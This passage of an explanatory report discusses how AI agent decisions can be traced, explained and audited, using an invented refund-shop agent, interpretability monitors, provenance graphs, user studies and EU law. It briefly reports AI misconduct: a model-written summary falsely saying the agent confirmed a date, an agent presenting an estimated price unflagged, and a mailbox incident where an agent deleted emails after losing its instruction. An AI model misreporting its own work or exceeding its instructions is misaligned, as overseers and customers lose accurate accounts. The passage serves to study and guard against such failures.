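Simpler measurements could already run during a decision. The model has to calculate its neuron activations anyway, so a program with access to them can monitor selected neurons with little extra computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses selected neurons to detect harmful text. They generally worked better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The *J-lens*, another tool from Anthropic,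 translates the activity at a middle layer into concepts with a single linear calculation per layer. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents, as an early result, an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning.

In the case of the customer with the false note about four complaints, the agent's message might mention only the shop's policy, while the J-lens shows that the concept "complaint" was active when the model decided to refuse. That would be a good reason to hold the message, but it wouldn't prove that the note caused the refusal, since the concept might be active simply because the model had read the note. To test whether it did, the shop would have to remove the note, or suppress the concept inside the model, and run the last step again.

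Large laboratories are moving in the same direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted in 2025 from fully reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now works on monitoring models' internal activity for unwanted behaviour that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. A shop could try such monitors itself if it runs an open model, but would depend on its provider if it rents a commercial one.

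## How is a large graph turned into an explanation people can use?

The lineage query for the refusal returned 16 nodes and 20 links, and the same query on a long 3D-printing run would return about 11,000 nodes. Few people would read either result. The customer mainly needs to know which date to dispute, and an employee who can still stop the message needs to know which page to open. *Atlas* (2026), a paper about a tool for examining long agent runs, argues that the right representation depends on the question.

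### Making the graph smaller

The simplest reduction keeps only the nodes that a lineage query can reach from the decision. In a coding run, this removes abandoned files and failed attempts. In the refund run, it removes nothing because every recorded item reached the final call. The shop would have to follow a narrower set of links, such as the derivations from the day count back to the carrier's page. This reduction also hides anything that never reached the model. If the program filtered out the outdated policy page with a 60-day limit, that page is not on any path to the refusal. But the customer may have read it before buying, which would explain the dispute.

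Software can also merge similar nodes. *Aggregation by Provenance Types* (2015) gives an exact rule for this. Every node has a type at level 0, such as Entity or Activity. Its types at levels 1, 2 and so on describe the paths of that length that lead back from it. For a chosen number k, the software merges all nodes whose types agree at every level from 0 to k, and then merges their links. The refund graph shrinks like this:

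| k | Nodes after merging |
|---|---|
| 0 | Entities (11), Activities (5) |
| 1 | Entities from outside (5), Entities that a step generated (6), Activities (5) |

At k = 1, the policy page and the carrier's page are in the same node, although the shop controls only one of them. The merged graph also links the Activities to the outside Entities, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the day counter used the policy page, when it used only its own request. A larger k keeps more of these distinctions but gives a larger graph.

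*Understanding Data Science Lifecycle Provenance via Graph Segmentation and Summarization* (2018) adds the option to ignore chosen properties, such as names or dates. It also warns that two nodes with identical labels and values may have very different origins. Merging a thousand printed layers into one typical layer would make the 3D-printing graph readable but would hide the one layer with a faulty sensor reading. A display that merges nodes should at least show how many were merged and let the reader open the group.

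Hiding system detail, such as retries, settings and file handling, seems safer, but it is hard to know what counts as detail. In the mailbox incident, compaction removed the instruction not to delete emails, even though compaction looks like routine maintenance.

Ranking by influence keeps the top few sources and drops the rest. Anbalagan and colleagues label each source High (0.70 or more), Medium or Low. In their investment example, the company's financial figures just reached High, while the financial news was Medium. They read this order as a sign that fundamentals, not news hype, drove the recommendation, but a difference of 0.04 in text similarity is weak evidence for that. Ranking by leave-one-out scores would drop both the policy page and the help page, because either page can make up for the loss of the other.

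The last method lays several runs over one another. Wu and colleagues build a *joined quotient graph* in four steps:

1. Describe each tool call by its tool, the form of its inputs and outputs, the neighbouring steps, and the original sources of its data.
2. Compare calls from different runs with a weighted sum, S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is the similarity of one part of the description, from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1.
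3. Group similar calls and draw each group as one node.
4. Redraw the links between groups, and count how many runs contain each one.

One example aligns three runs of a gene analysis. The best run took a direct path from the data to the result, while the other two made extra calls off that path. The refund shop could align 200 refund runs in the same way, and the normal procedure would stand out as a thick line.

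But the software also lets users fade or remove rarely used branches. If one agent looked up a false note about past complaints, that branch would be faded or removed first. A joined graph can also show a route that no run took. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the graph contains a path from A to C. Wu and colleagues use colour to show which run each part came from, which helps with a few runs but probably not with 200. They have not yet tested how well the similarity weights work.

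### Fixed sentences with blanks

A smaller graph is still a graph, and most customers would prefer a sentence. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, generate sentences from provenance without a language model. They decide what an explanation must contain before the system makes any decisions. They developed two cases with a credit rating agency and a local education authority, and simulated the decisions because the real data were personal. For a rejected credit card application, the method works as follows:

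1. An expert writes a requirement. The one labelled cs-1b says that the applicant must learn that the decision was automated and which main data it used. The expert adds a model text.
2. An engineer designs *provenance patterns*, which are small pieces of graph with blanks. One says that a record came from a provider. The bank's software fills in which record and which provider.
3. The engineer writes a query that starts at the decision and follows derivation links back, over any number of steps, to every record of the type "credit record".
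4. The engineer turns the model text into a sentence plan, which fixes the verb, the tense and the word order and leaves gaps for the query's results.
5. For each decision, software runs the query, fills the gaps and corrects the grammar.

One finished sentence starts "Your credit score was impacted by" and then names the applicant's salary and a late payment, each with a record number that can link to the record. For the bank's staff, a small dictionary replaces "your" with "their".

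The software only inserts records that the query found, so it can't add a late payment that isn't in the graph. But a person chose the word "impacted", which may be too strong for some of those records. The query returns every credit record that the decision derives from, whether it raised the score, lowered it or barely changed it. If the wording goes beyond what the graph contains, the same error will appear in every letter.

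The work took about two hours per sentence for the 12 sentences in the school case, and 6.5 hours per sentence for the 34 in the credit case. The credit figure includes some of the time spent building the underlying software. Huynh and colleagues estimated both figures from the dates of saved changes, and they did the engineering themselves, so a newcomer would probably be slower. They had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because the patterns hadn't captured a value that a sentence needed. Feedback on the sentences was very positive, but it came from twelve staff members of the two organisations, not from the applicants or parents who would receive them.

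They rejected generative AI because it can produce false statements, and a legally required explanation must not mislead. But their alternative requires the graph to follow a pattern that an engineer predicted. A credit check follows the same steps every time, whereas an agent chooses its steps, so it may call the day counter one day and compare the dates itself the next. When it compares the dates itself, a query for the counter's result finds nothing. The shop would need a fallback for those runs, such as passing the case to an employee.

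### Summaries that a model writes

A language model can summarise a run that nobody predicted, adjust the summary's length and write it in the customer's language. It can also connect two facts that the graph doesn't link, and the resulting sentence will read as well as one the graph supports.

The record the model starts from may already be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent. In one session, a participant read in the agent's log that a shopping cart held three items and believed it. The cart held two, so a faithful summary of the log would have repeated the error.

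Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. The users questioned the reliability of summaries written by the agents and preferred displays of observable actions. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction in AgentTrails, where a model can inspect the graph, fetch a tool's inputs and summarise what is on the screen, but "does not define provenance".

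The two approaches look like this for the refusal. With a template, the shop could write:

> Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. We counted 34 days from delivery on 2 May to your request on 5 June. The delivery date comes from the carrier's website. We saved it earlier and did not check it again on 5 June.

The query fills in the limit, the count, the dates and the name of the source. The last sentence appears only if the graph shows that the date came from a stored note and that no step on 5 June used the carrier's page. The text doesn't use the word "because", so it stays correct even if the shop hasn't tested what the refusal depended on.

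A model might write a smoother version, with four sentences. The third is false:

| Sentence | What the graph has to contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for an 80-euro refund on 5 June. | The message M with this content | True |
| The agent consulted the shop's policy, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. | A Use link to the policy page P, and content that supports the limit | True |
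| **It then confirmed with the carrier that the parcel had arrived on 2 May.** | A Use link from a step on 5 June to the carrier's page K | **False: only the earlier session used K** |
| Since 34 days had passed, it refused the refund. | The day count D, and a Depend-on link from the final call to D | The count is true; "since" needs a test |

The false sentence is plausible because all its parts are in the graph. The carrier, the parcel and 2 May are connected, but not by a check on 5 June. The sentence is also harmful, because an employee who believes the agent confirmed the date has no reason to open the carrier's page.

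Wang and colleagues call this type of error an *attributable hallucination*, meaning a statement derived from a source that does not support it. Here the sentence derives from note N, which contains the date but no confirmation. A program that only checks whether each sentence has a source would miss this error.

### Checking each sentence

The shop could catch the false sentence by having the model return, with every sentence, the IDs of the nodes it describes and the type of link it asserts. Ordinary code can then look up whether the graph contains that link. This lookup is exact, but the graph may be wrong or incomplete, and someone still has to check that the words match the link. "The agent received the policy page" needs only a Use link, "the agent copied the date" needs a Derive link, and "the agent refused because of the count" needs a Depend-on link. A model could attach a valid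 Use link to a sentence that uses "because". Limiting the model to a fixed list of verbs, grouped by type of link, would make such mismatches much easier to detect.

Measured error rates exist for a related check on research papers. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built software that splits both a model's answer and its source papers into single claims, matches them, and marks which claims in the answer have no match and which claims from the papers the answer left out. The researchers tested the splitting on two collections with existing lists of claims:

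| Collection | Share of listed claims found | Share of extracted claims that matched the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a model had generated from papers | 62% | 69% |
| Claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts | 88% | 63% |

The second column of figures probably understates the software's performance, because the software splits sentences more finely than the lists do. The first column matters more for safety, since the software can't check a claim it never extracts. On these texts it missed between 12% and 38% of the listed claims. The figures cover only the splitting, so any errors in matching claims to evidence would be additional.

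PaperTrail checks the evidence even more loosely. It flags similarity in meaning below 0.55, a threshold the researchers set using five examples to avoid too many alarms. The false sentence about the carrier would very likely pass because it closely resembles the note. Answers also took about 90 seconds on average, mainly because the model calls ran one after another. The refund shop could hold a message for that long, but a customer in a chat window might not wait.

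### Letting the reader ask for more

An explanation can also start short and grow. OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a collection of workshop papers, describes a system by Steven Wark and colleagues for an operator who supervises more than a dozen autonomous vehicles. The system turns a PROV graph into a tree with the main event at the centre. Each further level adds people, data and software that influenced the level before. The system then prunes the tree according to what the operator already knows and how busy they are, and a virtual storyteller reads out what remains.

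*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Polat et al., 2025) treats an explanation as a conversation in which users can ask a chatbot about whatever they don't understand. The chatbot explains the output of a program that learns to describe a category from examples. In one case the category was Oscar-winning actors, with Meryl Streep among the positive examples and Harrison Ford among the negative ones. The chatbot's prompt contains the chat history and a record of where the data came from and how the program extracted the examples.

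In one test conversation, a sceptical user asks about an actor who won an Oscar for something other than acting. The chatbot correctly answers that the record has no information on this, then suggests that the category probably covers only acting awards. That suggestion may well be right, but it comes from the model and not from the record, and a display should mark the difference.

The sceptical user was a language model too. Kalo and colleagues simulated six kinds of user, including an AI engineer, a business strategist and a curious citizen, and used ten category descriptions. Each conversation was limited to three turns. Another model then graded the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria:

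| Criterion | Lowest and highest average among the six simulated users |
|---|---|
| Correctness and fidelity | 4.2 to 5.0 |
| Relevance and focus | 3.8 to 4.8 |
| Clarity and structure | 3.8 to 4.4 |
| Appropriateness for the user | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| Depth and completeness | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| Engagement | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| Transparency | 3.4 to 4.0 |

Simulation makes it easy to compare many versions of a chatbot, and the lower scores for transparency and depth show where this one might improve. But no real people took part, so the scores don't establish whether people would understand the chatbot's explanations. Kalo and colleagues caution that simulated users don't necessarily behave like people, and they propose checking whether the scores predict results in real tasks.

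A conversation would help the refund customer by letting them ask a narrow question, such as "Where did you get 2 May?" A ready-made lineage query can answer that without a summary of the whole run.

### Trust is not the same as correct reliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on the agent. *Correct reliance* means accepting the agent's right decisions and rejecting its wrong ones. An explanation can change how much people trust the agent without helping them rely on it correctly.

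Suppose an employee reviews 100 refusals, of which 90 are right. If they approve all of them, they judge 90 cases correctly. Then a new display makes them suspicious, and they overturn ten refusals at random. They now trust the system less and judge less accurately, because on average they correct one mistake and reverse nine good decisions, which leaves 82 correct judgements.

In Anbalagan and colleagues' study of their ranked evidence panel, 25 professionals in AI development and 25 students tried the panel in guided sessions. At the end, they gave a thumbs up or down on whether the evidence helped them understand and trust the recommendation. Forty-six gave a thumbs up, including all the professionals. This single question combined understanding with trust, and the study had no control group with a different display or none. It also didn't measure participants' behaviour or test whether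 they could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The result shows that people liked the panel, but they might also have liked a misleading one.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations.

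In an OZCHI paper, Mor Vered and colleagues compared presenting an agent's reasoning in a fixed order with showing only the parts users asked for. Letting users choose reduced their workload, which is a benefit. It also increased their trust, but that isn't a benefit by itself, because their performance stayed the same.

The largest of these studies found only small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some versions had source icons, some had a confidence label or percentage, and some had no indicator. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was correct. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people could hardly tell them apart. A high-confidence signal raised ratings of both right and wrong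 answers by about as much as being correct did. Ratings with an indicator often didn't differ from ratings without one, and the indicators' effects on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the study mostly tests how a source icon affects people at first glance.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what confidence signals mean. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer. People could easily misread a "High" label beside a source in an influence panel in similar ways.

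### What people do with sources

Martin-Boyle and colleagues did measure behaviour. They asked researchers at NASA to edit two texts that a model had written about Mars missions, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations. The analysis covers 26 of the 38 participants and leaves out 12 who rushed through without using the system, entered gibberish, or ran into delays that kept them from engaging with the information.

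| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the model's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were larger than chance would easily explain. Participants trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text. Time pressure may be one reason they didn't edit more, since the guidance was to spend about 20 minutes on each task. The similarity score counts changed words whether or not the changes fixed mistakes. Participants were right to keep sentences that were already correct, so the study can't show whether they should have edited more.

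To measure correct reliance, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions together with a model's prepared answers, half of them wrong. They varied whether the answer came with an explanation, meaning a few sentences of supporting detail, and with links to sources:

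| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence when the model was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Seeing sources helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but with sources and no explanation they still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Explanations mostly made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Both sources and explanations made people more confident in their responses than the answer alone did, even when the model was wrong.

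The best display depends on how often the model is right. Adding explanations to sources raised the accuracy of people's judgements by 6.5 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. By these figures, showing both produces more correct judgements overall if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. A shop may still prefer sources alone, because missing a wrong refusal may be worse for it than double-checking a correct one.

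The benefit of sources seems to come partly from reading them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened a source may simply have been more careful. The sources were also real and mostly relevant, which a shop can't take for granted.

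People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Any Contradict link in the shop's graph, such as one from the signed delivery slip to note N, should therefore appear near the top of the screen rather than in a lower level of the tree.

### Looking for errors in an agent's run

Judging a single answer is easier than judging a run with dozens of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that searches the web. In the first, people used the agent's normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Six times, the agent estimated the price for young people because it couldn't find it, and only three participants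 noticed.

The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished runs. The *flowchart* showed the steps, the *citation* version linked parts of a text to screenshots, and the *specification* listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
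| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is tentative because the first column comes from only 23 judgements per summary, and each type of summary came with different tasks. The participants' comments make it more believable. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the plan, which was usually fine. The errors occurred when the agent carried out single steps, and a summary of the process can hide them.

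In the third study, people used a new interface built around the requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. This is a problem because reviewers are less likely to recheck a decision they feel confident about.

Yan and colleagues got a better result with VibeTrace, a system that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram with failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, half with the diagram and half with the agent's usual text log. With the diagram, they were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

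The diagram helped one user see why an agent that had compared two interface designs failed to produce the requested web page. It showed three red steps, all in one branch. The first came from a search service's limit on requests and did no harm, since later searches worked. The other two came from the agent's attempts to save its notes without a tool for writing files. It first tried to put the whole text into one command, which the computer rejected, and then called a writing tool that it didn't have. The user looked at the red steps, then read the summary at the end of the run, and saw that the agent needed write access.

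The two sets of results are consistent. People asked where an error lies already know that there is one, and software can easily colour a failed command red. The people checking the aquarium price, however, had to notice an estimate that no software had flagged. The refund decision is like the aquarium case. The agent read the policy, counted the days and checked the account without any step failing, so a flowchart of the run would look reasonable.

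A specification would serve the employee better:

| Requirement or assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| The request came within 30 days of delivery | No: the count is 34 |
| The customer's account is active and owns the order | Yes |
| Assumption: the parcel arrived on 2 May | Copied from the carrier's page in an earlier session; not checked since |

The last row should link to both the saved copy of the carrier's page and the live page, so that the employee can compare the dates with two clicks. To test whether the table improves decisions, the shop could add refusals it knows are wrong to the employees' normal work, show some employees the table and others the plain message, and make sure none of the test messages are sent. It should count how many wrong refusals each group stops and how many correct ones it overturns, because asking employees whether they found the table helpful wouldn't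 show whether their decisions improved.

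## Would the record satisfy an auditor, a court or the person affected?

An employee who holds back a refusal needs the record for a few minutes. If the shop sends the refusal and the customer disputes it, an auditor or a judge may need the same record months later. They will want to know who was responsible as well as where the date came from, and they can't take the shop's word for what the record contains.

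*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes using records of data flow to hold people and organisations to account for automated decisions. Decision provenance covers the inputs to a decision, how systems processed them, what followed from the decision, and which people or organisations were involved. Accountability here means working out who is responsible for an outcome and who owes an explanation to whom.

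They are mainly concerned with systems that several organisations run together. In one example, a sensor feeds a model, a database stores the model's predictions, and a second model uses them to choose an action. Each part may belong to a different company, so a faulty sensor reading at one company can cause problems at another.

The refund case is a smaller example of this, since the shop relied on the carrier's date. Tracing the date to the carrier doesn't release the shop from its duty to answer the customer, but it may help the shop recover the 80 euros if their contract makes the carrier liable for wrong dates.

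Singh and colleagues also propose that programs act on provenance before a decision. For example, a rule could keep a person's data away from a model unless that person has agreed to fully automated decisions.

Singh and colleagues don't expect such records to explain a model's inner workings, but an investigator would learn which component to examine next and whose it is. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test the benefits it lists for regulators, companies and users. Singh and colleagues also see a serious obstacle: the organisation keeping the record may be held liable for what it shows.

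### Can anyone believe the record?

Judging by their published descriptions, the operator of any agent system that Wang and colleagues reviewed could edit, shorten or reorder its log, though some systems may have protections that the descriptions leave out. An editable log is good enough for debugging, where the people who keep it also read it, but not for an audit.

A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable by extending the content hash from a single text to a whole series of records:

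1. The program computes the hash of the first record.
2. It joins this hash to the second record and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It does the same for every further record, so each hash depends on all the records before it.
4. It regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the shop, such as an auditor, who stores it with the time.

If rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", then

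hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Suppose the carrier's page showed 12 May and the agent wrongly copied 2 May. After the customer complains, someone at the shop changes the saved copy of the page to match the note. A toy hash function is enough to show the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97:

| Record | Original value | Original hash | Value after the change | New hash |
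|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery day on the saved page | 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Delivery day in note N | 2 | 25 | 2 | 22 |
| Day count D | 34 | 90 | 34 | 60 |
| Refusal, coded as 1 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 19 |

The auditor has 28 on file, but the shop's records now give 19. With this toy function, the shop could easily find other false records that give 28. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real function such as SHA-256.

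The fourth step is essential because, if nobody outside the shop holds the hash 28, the shop can recompute every hash and present a consistent chain that ends in 19. It can also delete the refusal, which leaves a shorter but valid chain that ends in 90. If the shop sends out a hash only once a day, in the evening, it can rewrite that day's records until then.

A *digital signature* ties a record to whoever holds a particular private key. The signer keeps this key secret but can give anyone the matching public key. The signer's software computes the signature from the record's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact record.

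The shop can sign an altered record as easily as an unaltered one, so its signature does little to reassure a customer. If the carrier signed the delivery date it sent, that would be better evidence, because the shop couldn't forge the signature and the carrier would find it hard to deny having sent that date.

*Remote attestation* gives evidence about the software that wrote the record. In a typical design it works like this:

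1. While the computer starts, a protected chip stores hashes of the software and settings that it loads.
2. The chip signs these hashes with a key that the software can't read.
3. A separate verifier compares them with the hashes of an approved version and issues a signed result.
4. The logging program attaches this result to its records.

An auditor can then tell whether the logging program that ran was the approved one or a modified one. Someone still has to read the approved program's code to check whether it records everything it should.

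All three methods protect a record only once it exists. If nobody connected a tool to the capture software, a call to that tool goes unrecorded and leaves no break in the chain. If the carrier's page was wrong, the shop can correctly hash, sign and attest the wrong date. Wang and colleagues point out that an attested graph can also contain a Support link that a judge got wrong.

### A draft architecture for auditing agents

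Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) combine these methods in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They assume that the auditor doesn't trust the agent, so the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, and the auditor compares them. A shared ID connects all the records of one run, and each record has the ID of an earlier event that led to it.

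The draft has four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Messages, approvals and refusals | The customer's request and the agent's reply |
| Action | What happened at the point where an action took effect | The day counter's own record of the two dates it received |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | The agent allows a second agent to look up delivery dates for ten minutes |
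| Authorization transition | A change in what the agent may do | An employee approves a payment above the agent's limit |

The last two types also cover whether the agent was allowed to act, which a lineage query over data leaves out. The refund agent might have all its facts right and still have no authority to pay 80 euros. In one example, the ID of an earlier event is supposed to identify the message that motivated an action, but the ID alone shows only that the message came first.

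For important records, the draft adds a *transparency log*, a list whose operator can add entries but not change or remove them. The log is designed so that two auditors can't receive different versions of its history. It returns a receipt for each record, after which nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed at that time with that content. The shop should register a record before the record leaves its systems, or as soon as the network allows. Kuehlewind and Birkholz distinguish logging from attestation, which concerns whether the record is authentic.

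They also state that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened on its side, or operators who all conspire to give the same false account. The design also does nothing to make the model behind the agent pursue the right goals.

If the carrier had logged that it sent 12 May, comparing that log with the shop's edited copy of the web page would have exposed the change. But the carrier gains nothing from keeping such a log for the shop's customers, so the shop would probably have to require it by contract. The draft is also far from a standard, because it expired on 19 November 2026, its field names are placeholders, and several of the specifications it relies on don't exist yet.

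### What privacy costs the explanation

A record complete enough to rerun the refusal contains the customer's messages, the order and every tool result. Agent records can also contain passwords, confidential documents and notes about other people. Anyone who breaks into the provenance database gets all of this in one place.

The shop can reduce the risk with *redaction*, which means removing or hiding parts of a record. This is easier if the chain contains only a hash of each text and the text is stored elsewhere, because the shop can then delete the text without breaking the chain. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend a similar arrangement for conversations, so that a public log never holds their content.

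A hash alone is weak protection for a short text. Someone who wants to know the delivery date behind a hash can hash every date in the year until one matches, which takes at most 366 attempts. The program should therefore add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and delete the number when it deletes the text.

Even then, an entry in a public log reveals that an interaction took place and when. The shared IDs can reveal the size and shape of a run, and they let outsiders follow one customer's activity across services. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using different IDs for different services, or replacing the earlier part of the chain with a meaningless code whenever a record leaves the company. An outside auditor then needs the company's help to follow the chain, even though outside audits are meant to reduce reliance on the company.

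Wang and colleagues see the same conflict between privacy and protection against tampering, since redaction can remove what a verifier needs to check. They suggest protecting only the graph's structure, meaning its nodes, links and order. An auditor could then detect a deleted or reordered step without reading any messages, but couldn't check whether note N matched the carrier's page.

Another problem is that an explanation can reveal a source its reader is not allowed to see. Suppose the shop also has an agent that decides who can pay in instalments, and it refuses a customer after reading a complaint from the customer's neighbour. Quoting the complaint would expose the neighbour, and even its date might identify them.

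Silently leaving out the complaint would be worse than saying that something was withheld, because the customer would see only the remaining sources and would probably blame one of them for the refusal. The shop could state that it has withheld one source, but this still reveals something and gives the customer nothing specific to dispute. If a model writes the explanation, the program should remove restricted sources from the graph before the model reads it. Otherwise, the explanation may hint at the complaint.

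Retention limits also cause problems. If the shop deletes all texts after six months, a customer who complains in the eighth month will find a chain of hashes but no delivery date. Keeping everything for years may not help much either, because the model provider may have withdrawn the model by then, in which case nobody could rerun the refusal.

A better compromise is to run the important tests early and keep their results. A one-line record that the agent paid when the count was 24 takes almost no space and contains little personal data. The shop could keep that line with the delivery date and the name of its source, and delete the rest of the context. But it could then no longer run any test it hadn't thought of at the time.

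### What the law asks for

Only some of the relevant rules applied in early December 2026:

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep these logs for at least six months | The same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations must explain certain decisions to the people affected | General start date 2 August 2026, but its present effect is unclear |
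| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Organisations must give people access to their data and explain certain automated decisions | Applies |
| US Regulation B | Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit | Applies |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Banks should manage the risks of their models | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The 2027 date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include employment, education and access to essential services. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that judges whether customers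 can afford instalments may well be, because Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

#### Logging

Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires logs that help people monitor how a system works and notice when it becomes risky. It doesn't require the logs to record the source of every input, and it doesn't mention hash chains or signatures. An ordinary trace might therefore be enough for most uses. Unlike a trace, a provenance graph lets an inspector find every decision that relied on a faulty source. With either record, the inspector would still have to judge whether those decisions were wrong.

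The 2026 amendments also strengthen the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises some systems built on general-purpose models. The Office can order a company to explain such a system and keep the data needed for an investigation, and it can fine a company for misleading answers. A shop that deletes its records on a fixed schedule needs a way to stop deletion when it receives such an order.

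#### Article 86

The right to an explanation covers only some decisions. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

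A lineage answer covers the first part well. It can show that the agent read a credit report, that it recommended a refusal, and whether an employee approved it. For the second part, lineage only lists the inputs that might have mattered. Someone still has to find out which ones did, and explain why an unpaid bill should count against the customer at all.

Recital 171 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Naming the source does this because the customer learns whom to contact about a false entry.

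It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended start dates, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. A customer could argue that the right only requires the system to be on the Annex III list. The shop could reply that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, when the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start to apply.

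The amended Article 111 seems to favour the shop. Read literally, it exempts high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

#### The GDPR

Provenance records closely fit one requirement of the EU's data protection law, which already applies. When an organisation holds personal data that it didn't collect from the person concerned, Article 15 lets that person ask for any available information about the source. If the refund customer asked where the shop got the date 2 May, the shop could answer with the link from note N to the carrier's page, without needing an influence test or access to the model.

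The same article requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. When Singh and colleagues wrote in 2018, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor.

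The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. On this reasoning, the shop wouldn't meet its duty by sending the customer the whole refund graph.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a question about influence. For the refund, the shop could write that it would have paid if the parcel had arrived on 6 May or later. Unless fixed code checked the limit, the shop has to rerun the decision with the later date before writing this. The model's own account of its reasons can't replace the rerun, because it may leave out what changed the answer.

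The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The shop could handle the neighbour's complaint this way if it has kept a copy.

The duty to explain the logic applies only when no person has a meaningful part in the decision and the effects are legal or similarly significant. An 80-euro refusal may not be significant enough, although the contract in the Austrian case was for only 10 euros a month.

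#### North America

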